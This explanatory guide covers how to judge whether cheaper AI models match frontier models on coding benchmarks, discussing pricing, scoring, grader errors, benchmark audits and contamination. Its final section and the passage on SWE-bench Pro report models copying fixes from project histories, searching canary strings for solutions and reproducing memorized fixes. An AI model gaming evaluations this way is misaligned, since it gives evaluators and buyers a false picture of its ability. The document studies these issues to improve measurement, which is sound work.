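# How to measure whether a cheaper AI model is close to a frontier model on coding tasks

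## Model tiers, coding benchmarks and the meanings of "close"

Companies that develop large language models, which learn from text and code and can write both, usually sell several at different prices. The most expensive is normally the most capable. The cheaper ones tend to respond faster, and companies often claim they program nearly as well as the best model. Testing such a claim means giving both models the same programming tasks, grading their output, and deciding whether the difference in scores is small enough to ignore.

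OpenAI made a typical claim when it released two models on November 17, 2026. The cheaper one, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on Cognition's coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, at about one-fifth of the cost, according to the launch summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Astra represents the frontier in this comparison, though strictly a frontier model is the strongest model available from any provider at the time. The gap is the frontier model's score minus the cheaper model's score on the same tasks, in percentage points.

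### Tiers and token prices

A tier is a price and capability level at which a provider sells its models. In late 2026, Anthropic's tiers, from cheapest to most expensive, were Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. OpenAI's best-known tiers were Luna, Sol and Astra, and it also had Terra, between Luna and Sol.

Both companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Input tokens are everything the model receives, such as instructions, files and command output. Output tokens are everything it generates, including its reasoning. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except that the Luna price comes from an earlier OpenAI price list and the Terra price from an OpenAI rate card for enterprise customers.

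| Provider | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
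| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 |

Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus, and Opus twice as much as Sonnet, but Sonnet costs twenty times as much as Haiku on short prompts. The two companies charge the same prices in their lowest and highest tiers, and for Sonnet and Sol. Version numbers do not rank models across tiers. For example, Fable 5.2 is in a higher tier than Opus 5.5.

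Providers also describe the work each tier is meant for. Osmani (2026), in *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, recommends starting most coding on Opus. He suggests Sonnet for well-scoped jobs such as a bug fix, Haiku for simple high-volume work such as sorting and extracting text, and Fable for the hardest technical projects and long unattended runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. A benchmark of short, clearly described bug fixes therefore tests work that providers expect a middle tier to do well.

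To turn token prices into a bill, multiply each count of tokens by its rate and add:

charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) / 1,000,000

Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored, costs less than new input. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.20 and the output costs $0.30, for a total of $0.50 before a small fee for running time. The same number of tokens would cost $1.00 on Fable, $0.25 on Sonnet and about $0.013 on Haiku.

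Two models rarely use the same number of tokens, though. One may work for longer than the other, and they may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that one long prompt took about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. The token price had fallen tenfold, so the price of reading that prompt fell about eightfold.

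### Three comparisons that go by the same name

A claim that a cheap model matches an expensive one can compare two tiers that a company sells at the same time. OpenAI's claim about Sol and Astra does this, as does *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026), which reports that Haiku 5.5 approaches Sonnet 5.5's benchmark numbers. Customers can use this comparison to judge whether the higher tier is worth its price today. It is also the easiest comparison to run fairly, because one company can run both models in the same software. However, that company chooses the tests and has an interest in the result.

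Other claims compare a new cheap model with an older expensive one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (October 2025) says the model codes about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which was state of the art five months earlier, at one-third of the cost. OpenAI made a comparable claim for GPT-6.2 Sol. Newsroom America reports that it scored above GPT-6 Astra, then less than eleven weeks old, on an evaluation named LifeVal at about one-seventh of the cost. Such results show how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper, but they don't measure the gap to the current frontier, which has usually moved in the meantime.

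Comparisons between providers are the hardest to make under equal conditions. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives FrontierCode 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at the "xhigh" thinking setting and Carbon at "medium", so some of the eight-point gap between them may come from the setting. The scores were also soon out of date, because OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Franzen published them on November 9.

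### One task from start to finish

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of grading them. SWE-bench Verified, an older and widely cited example, has 500 tasks from twelve popular open-source Python projects. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) explain how one of its tasks works.

Each task starts from a repair that people have already made to a software project. Somebody reported a fault in a written note called an issue, somebody else proposed a change to the code, and the project's maintainers accepted it. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository, meaning all the project's code files, as it was just before the repair. It does not receive the human repair or the tests that will decide its grade.

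The model cannot open a file by itself. It works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, sets its limits and runs its loop. Brand and Denain call this software a scaffold. The model and harness together make up a coding agent. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, such as one to search the code for a word. The harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. SWE-Agent, for example, is a harness with a search tool, a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, and an editor that checks the code for errors as the model changes it. The loop ends when the model submits its change, called a patch, or reaches a limit.

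A program grades each patch by applying it to the old repository and running two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed because of the bug and should now pass. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and should still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that is nearly right scores zero. In one task that Brand and Denain examined and class as flawed, the issue mentions a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes, so an agent that fixes only the reported case scores zero.

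One complete try by one agent at one task is an attempt. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. With N tasks and k attempts at each, of which c_i succeed on task i, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (c_i / k)

If an agent solves one task on all three attempts and another on one of three, its pass@1 over the two tasks is (1 + 1/3) / 2, or 67%. *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, also averages the attempts within each task before averaging across tasks, with three attempts per task. Some scores look like pass@1 but give passing attempts different amounts of credit. In the firm's version of FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, depending on lesser checks. An agent that passes all the essential checks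 on half its attempts could score anywhere from 35% to 50%.

Some harnesses also produce several solutions and submit the one that looks best. Brand and Denain prefer the score from a single run because it is closer to what people get from a coding tool.

The last basic term is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and between its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI notes that raising the level doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens used. Willison had Haiku 5.5 write code to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At low effort, this took seven seconds and cost about 0.09 cents. At max, it took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much. Osmani points out that more effort cannot supply knowledge or skill that a model lacks. A benchmark score therefore describes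 a model in a particular harness at a particular effort level, so the model's name alone doesn't fully identify what was tested.

### Five meanings of "close"

Suppose a frontier model and a cheaper model each attempt ten tasks three times. A real test would need far more tasks, but ten are enough to show how the meanings of "close" differ. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
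|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 30 |
| Cheaper model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 17 of 30 |

In everyday use, "close" means a small score gap. Pass@1 is 60.0% for the frontier model and 56.7% for the cheaper one, a gap of 3.3 points. Whether that is close depends on the margin, which is the largest gap that counts as close. With a margin of five points, these two models are close. An honest tester sets the margin before seeing any results. A word like "approaches" in a launch report doesn't specify a margin.

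"Close" can also mean that both models solve the same tasks. If a task counts as solved when at least two of the three attempts succeed, the frontier model solves tasks 1 to 6, and the cheaper model solves tasks 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. Only one model solves each of tasks 5 to 9, so the discordance, the share of tasks that only one model solves, is 50%. The cheaper model solves one more task in total, but it would be a poor replacement for a company whose daily work looks like tasks 5 and 6. Someone able to use both models would benefit, because together they solve nine of the ten tasks.

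The gap is much wider when a task counts only if the model succeeds on all three attempts. In the example, the frontier model does this on six of the ten tasks (60%) and the cheaper model on two (20%), a gap of 40 points, even though their average scores are nearly the same. The frontier model consistently solves or fails a given task, while the cheaper model solves many tasks on some attempts but not others.

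"Close" can also mean equal quality at lower cost. Suppose an attempt costs $3.00 with the frontier model and $0.80 with the cheaper one, and that at a higher effort level the cheaper model also scores 60%, at $1.50 an attempt. It then matches the frontier model's average score for half the money, and a buyer who cares only about score and cost would prefer it. A lower token price does not guarantee a lower cost per task. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $12.82 a task, while Fable 5.2 at high effort reached nearly the same score for $6.72, even though Opus tokens cost half as much.

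Finally, "close" may mean a short lag, measured as the months since a frontier model first matched the cheaper model's current score. If frontier models first reached 57% on these ten tasks fourteen months ago, the cheaper model is fourteen months behind, which is a long time in a market where OpenAI replaced its top model in under eleven weeks. A small gap in scores means a long lag when frontier scores have been rising slowly, and a large gap can mean a lag of only a few weeks when they have just jumped.

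In this example, the cheaper model scores close to the frontier model and costs less, but it is much less reliable and much slower. It solves one more task than the frontier model, but on five of the ten tasks only one of the two models succeeds. OpenAI's figures for Sol and Astra cover the score gap and the cost, but not whether the two models solve the same FrontierCode tasks or how consistently each solves them.

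### Who needs the answer

Buyers care mostly about money, but which meaning of "close" matters to them depends on the job. Someone who reads every patch before accepting it can tolerate an unreliable model that is cheap to rerun, but someone who leaves an agent working overnight needs reliability and should look at results from repeated attempts before average scores. Osmani advises developers weighing more effort against a bigger model to compare both on their own work, which is sensible because no public benchmark has the same mix of tasks as a particular company.

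Developers who route work between models need to know which tasks the cheaper model fails. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes Fable or Opus planning a job and handing pieces of it to many copies of Haiku running in parallel. Osmani recommends Haiku or Sonnet for side tasks such as searching files and reading logs, because wrong answers there are easy to spot and the main model still handles the judgment calls. Whether the average gap is three points or thirty matters less to these developers than whether they can recognize in advance the tasks the cheaper model will fail, or at least catch the failures afterwards.

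People who base safety and policy decisions on measured capability worry instead that a small coding gap may lead them to treat two models as interchangeable. OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Sol falls below it, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI rates both of them "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. A regulator who relied only on the half-point gap on FrontierCode would have put the two in the same class for self-improvement, contrary to OpenAI's assessment. One who assumed that the cheaper model must be safer would have been wrong about cybersecurity.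 The lag in months is also most useful to policymakers, because it indicates how long they have before an ability that first appears at $8 per million input tokens is available for $2, or for ten cents.

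## How tasks and grading set the size of a gap

In June 2026, two coding benchmarks ranked the same two models in opposite orders. *DeepSWE v1.1* (Datacurve, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 67% of the DeepSWE tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59%. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Both give results for each model at its best effort level, so the tasks and the grading are the likelier causes of the reversal.

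The size of a gap, like its direction, can change with the test. The Terminal-Bench team found that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 of its benchmark (83.8% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0 (33.8% to 21.1%). If "close" means within five points, Opus 4.8 was close to Fable 5 only on version 2.1.

### Hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified grades solutions with hidden tests, and most of its tasks are small. Brand and Denain report that engineers expected 39% of the tasks to take someone familiar with the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. Two models that both handle small repairs well will get similar scores on this benchmark, even if they differ greatly on longer tasks.

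SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, uses the same kind of grading on larger tasks, and 731 of them are public. Scale Labs reports that the best models at the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%, when most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Hidden tests take little compute to run and need no human judgment. But programmers usually wrote them to check one specific fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

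### Tasks that state how they will be graded

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job to do through a computer's command line. In one task from version 4.0, the agent must build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The prompt names the new library, lists features the agent can leave out, and describes both parts of the hidden grading: the results must match NetworkX 3.4.2's, and the new code must run at least 5,000 times faster on average. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses this prompt as an example of one that leaves the agent nothing to infer about what the user wants.

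When an agent can time its own code and keep improving it until it is fast enough, a gap between models mostly reflects technical skill. Much everyday work also involves finding out what counts as good enough.

Even detailed instructions need checking. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team corrected 19 tasks, some of which had unclear instructions or gave inconsistent results, and removed eight others. Its version numbers now distinguish changes to the tasks or the agent's working environment, which require testers to run the models again, from changes to the grader alone, which let them regrade the stored work. Comparing a frontier model's score from one version with a cheaper model's score from another therefore doesn't give a valid gap.

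### Grading for code that a project would accept

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch (accept it into the project's code). More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing and style.

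Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check:

| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts names and similar details so that the tests fit the patch |
| Existing features, build and formatting still work | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The grader runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
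| The patch stays within its scope | Limits on which files may change and by how much |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model compares the patch with written criteria |

The maintainer who writes a task marks the essential checks as blockers, which a patch must pass to be merged and to score above zero. A patch that passes them all earns the weighted share of checks it passed:

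score = Σ (weight × result) / Σ weight, where each result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail

The benchmark gives both a pass rate and a score, and the gap between two models can depend on which is used. Suppose two models each clear all the blockers on 40% of their attempts. If one averages 95% on those attempts and the other 75%, their scores are 38% and 30%, an eight-point gap even though their pass rates are equal.

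In one task, the agent has to add a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in a C++ project. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The printed output was correct, so a test of the output would have passed. The patch failed a blocker because, if someone later changed where the new function sends its text, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

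Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can work out from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a parallel piece of code, a thorough agent fixes it in both places. Cognition also lists preferences that users often leave unsaid, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it.

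The best evidence that this kind of grading changes results comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests.

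The tests missed a difference in code quality between models. METR had 61 test-passing patches by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the same 95 issues, but it found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. These are 2025 models, and they had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

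Quality grading also has errors. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Dan Luu examined Senior SWE-Bench, another benchmark with quality criteria. It counts a patch as "tasteful" only if it is less than twice as long as the reference solution. For one task, the reference replaces a single line, which counts as two lines (one deleted and one added), so a tasteful patch can have at most three. Opus 4.7's patch failed because it spread the same expression over several lines for readability, though the code looked to Luu identical in meaning to the reference.

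### OpenAI's two audits

In 2026, OpenAI audited both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found many tasks whose tests don't match their instructions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covers the 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't specify. In 26, they check for extra functions that aren't in the issue. The remaining seven have other flaws.

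In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a patch written by a person that fixed three bugs. The model gets a description of only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

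The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true figure may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% in 2025, after checking 40 tasks that the leading agents failed. Both studies covered tasks that models tended to fail, so they were unlikely to reveal many tests that are too lenient.

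OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, less than five months later, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. It did so because of a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and studying why attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%.

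It sorts the flaws into four kinds:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details that the prompt doesn't give | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | It leaves out a requirement that the tests check and that the model can't reasonably infer | Reasonable work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
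| Misleading prompt | It contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behavior | Work that follows the instructions fails |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt. The instructions asked for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed them failed.

The best score on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The score can be this high even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because a model can still pass a broken task. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound, so a model that solved all of them would also have to pass 56 broken ones to reach that score. By the engineers' count, it would have to pass 105 broken ones.

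Some of those passes can come from tasks whose tests have low coverage. The agents identified this as the main flaw in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Even a model that passed all of these would need more passes from tasks with other flaws, 26 by the agents' count or 36 by the engineers'. It could get them by happening to choose the name that the tests check for, by following the project's habits more closely than the prompt required, or by having memorized the original fix.

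Broken tasks can therefore create a score gap between two equally good models. Suppose both solve all 531 sound tasks, but one passes 56 of the 200 broken ones and the other passes 20. They score 80.3% and 75.4%, and the whole five-point gap comes from broken tasks.

OpenAI stood to benefit if evaluators dropped SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 31 on that benchmark in Artificial Analysis's coding index, against 64 to 84 on the index's other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, because some models had copied answers from the projects' histories. That change alone raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 on the index, moving it past Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, which scored 73.

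### How grading errors shrink a gap

A short formula shows how much grading errors matter. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that are truly correct. The grader passes a share s of the correct attempts and a share f of the faulty ones. The measured score is then

measured score = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

If s and f are the same for both models, subtracting one score from the other removes the f at the front:

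measured gap = (s − f) × true gap

If s = 0.85 and f = 0.10, the grader fails 15% of correct work and passes 10% of faulty work, and the multiplier is 0.75. A frontier model that is correct on 80% of its attempts scores 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 70%. A cheaper model that is correct on 60% scores 55%, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 15. A true gap of six points would appear as 4.5 and fall within a five-point margin.

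When the error rates are the same for both models and s is above f, these errors can only make the models look closer than they are. A tester who knows s and f can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (s − f), but this also magnifies random error in the measurement.

Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, has estimated both rates, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, so s = 0.76, f = 0.085 and the multiplier is about 0.68. The corresponding error rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%, which give a multiplier of about 0.99.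 On these figures, a true gap of ten points would appear as 6.8 points on SWE-bench Pro and 9.9 on DeepSWE.

A language model that judges quality can be much less consistent. Luu had Senior SWE-Bench's grading model judge the same patches ten times and found that the official verdict differed from the typical one 21% of the time. If the typical verdict is right and errors are equally common in both directions, s is 0.79, f is 0.21, and the measured gap is 58% of the true one. Switching to another grading model cut the number of patches rated "tasteful" by more than half for both models Luu checked.

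### When the errors differ between models

The simple formula fails if the grader treats the two models' work differently. Each model then needs its own s and f, and the measured gap can be too small, too large or entirely false. In this table, the three numbers for each model are p, s and f.

| Case | Frontier model | Cheaper model | True gap | Measured scores | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
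| Same error rates | 0.80, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.85, 0.10 | 20 | 70% and 55% | 15 |
| Strict tests happen to fit the frontier model's habits | 0.70, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.10 | 0 | 66% and 59% | 7 |
| Strict tests happen to fit the cheaper model's habits | 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.10 | 10 | 66% and 66% | 0 |
| Lenient tests pass the cheaper model's partial repairs | 0.80, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.85, 0.30 | 20 | 70% and 63% | 7 |

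The last case is a particular risk when the cheaper model tends to produce repairs that look right but leave something out, because low-coverage tests would hide that weakness. Strict tests can err in either direction, because a model may match the expected names through good judgment, luck or memory. Average error rates for a benchmark can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to reread a sample of passes and failures from each model.

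Whether a patch is correct also depends on the purpose of the test. Opus 4.8's warning patch is correct when judged by what the program prints, but faulty when judged by whether it should be merged. A grader that is nearly perfect at checking output can still have a high f when used to decide what to merge, as METR's maintainers showed.

### DeepSWE and the interests of benchmark makers

DeepSWE is meant to avoid the flaws of tests taken from past code fixes. It has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Datacurve writes the tasks from scratch, and each has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does rather than how it is implemented.

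DeepSWE still has errors. June Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each task's reference solution through that task's grader, and four of the 113 failed. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software environment. In June, Datacurve revised the benchmark. It removed unreliable tests and moved grading to a separate, clean environment. Most scores moved by a few points, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, while GPT-5.5 at its highest tested effort fell from 70% to 67%. The gap between them shrank from 42 points to 30 on the same tasks, though random variation may explain part of the change.

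Luu's main objection to DeepSWE is that its tasks may not resemble a particular programmer's work. With both models at xhigh effort, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 13 points overall, but did better on only 57 tasks, worse on 22 and equally well on 34. Of the four Rust tasks on which the models differed, Luu found only one even vaguely like anything he had done in the past year.

Cognition, which sells Devin, and Datacurve, which sells coding data to AI developers, have each published an analysis in which their own benchmark has far fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues put FrontierCode's advantage at 81%, but they apply that figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to all grading errors in another. Cognition also keeps its tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the criteria as Kim checked DeepSWE's. Terminal-Bench is developed openly, but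 it receives funding from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it ranks.

The criticism of SWE-bench Pro is still credible, because OpenAI, Cognition and Datacurve have different interests and reached similar conclusions by different methods. The exact error rates are less trustworthy, especially those a company reports for its own benchmark.

### Real requests are shorter

Benchmark prompts usually contain more information than the requests people type. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real users of coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark descriptions, which often also explain how to reproduce the fault and what should happen instead.

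The researchers then shortened and rephrased 381 of the benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. They ran seven models three times on both versions, all in the same harness. Every model did worse on the short requests, by 6.4 points on average. The gaps between models changed less consistently, as these figures from their results show:

| Models compared | Gap with original prompts | Gap with short requests |
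|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 (strongest and weakest) | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro and MiMo V2.5 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus and MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The large gaps narrowed because each model lost a similar fraction of its score, between 10% and 16%, so the stronger models lost more points. The gap between DeepSeek's two tiers stayed the same, while Xiaomi's two MiMo models went from nearly tied to 3.3 points apart. MiMo V2.5 Pro also moved ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, but only by half a point, less than the typical variation between runs.

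Kim, Gwon and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, so their results don't show how short requests affect the gap between a cheap model and the frontier. FrontierCode 2.0 suggests that the gap could grow, since its short prompts and unstated requirements separate models more clearly than its predecessor did. The difference may depend on whether the agent can find the missing information itself. In FrontierCode, an agent can infer the unstated requirements from the project, so a model that looks carefully does better. Cutting a sentence from an old SWE-bench task may instead remove information that exists nowhere else, so even a strong model has to guess.

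For bug fixes, the most useful missing information was how the program should behave once fixed. Removing it lowered the scores of all four models in a follow-up test by 7 to 9 points each. A user who adds this information should therefore get better results from either model, with little change in the gap between them.

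## Contamination and answers looked up during the test

Even a perfect grader can't distinguish a fix the model worked out from one it already had. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing. An agent can also find the published fix during the test and copy it. Both raise scores, often by different amounts for different models, which changes the measured gap between them.

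### Where the answers come from

A company that trains a model on public code probably trains it on many of the fixes that SWE-bench Verified's tasks are based on, even if it never trains on the benchmark itself. Brand and Denain note that Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the tasks, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Open training datasets also contain issues and accepted changes from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code.

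After a benchmark is published, its tasks, tests and reference solutions can end up in training data, along with other people's discussions of them. Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and filter them out of their training data. This protects the benchmark only if developers do the filtering. An agent with internet access can also search for the string to find the solution, a trick Artificial Analysis mentions in the instructions for its cheating checker.

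An agent that hasn't memorized the answer can still look it up during the attempt. It can search the web, open the accepted change on GitHub, or read the project's git history, which records every change to the code. If the tester's copy of that history includes changes made after the issue was reported, the agent can display the fix with a single command.

### OpenAI's probe for memorized fixes

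OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given each task's ID, description, tests and human-written fix. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions and supply the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. Because GPT-5 might have given away the solution, another judge checked the strongest cases for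 such leaks.

All three models reproduced fixes. GPT-5.2, given only part of a sentence from the issue, wrote out a change to Django's login code. Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the issue and the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

OpenAI published examples but no count of the fixes each model could reproduce, so the probe can't show which model's score gained most from contamination. The probe also relied on persistent questioning, and a model that reproduces a fix that way may not do so while repairing the bug. A model that can't reproduce the fix may still have memorized a useful name from it.

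The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, but the problem remains. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to footnotes in two launch announcements. OpenAI mentions evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro in the one for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic says in the one for Opus 4.7 that its screens flagged some problems on three versions of SWE-bench.

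Recent scores on SWE-bench Verified are also suspiciously high. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol as of September 2026. To score 97%, a model has to pass at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found flawed, and it may pass some of them from memory. The three models' similar scores are therefore poor evidence that they are equally good at fixing bugs.

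### How contamination changes a gap

A simple model shows the effect. Let p be the share of tasks that a model can solve by its own ability, c the share it saw in training, and r the chance that it recalls a fix it has seen. Recall raises the score only on the tasks the model would otherwise fail, which are a share 1 − p of the total. So

score = p + c × r × (1 − p)

Suppose the frontier model can solve 60% of the tasks and the cheaper one 50%. Suppose also that a model exposed to 30% of the tasks (c = 0.3) can reproduce the fixes for half of those (r = 0.5), so c × r = 0.15.

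| Models that saw the tasks | Frontier model's score | Cheaper model's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| Both | 66.0% | 57.5% | 8.5 |
| Only the cheaper model | 60.0% | 57.5% | 2.5 |
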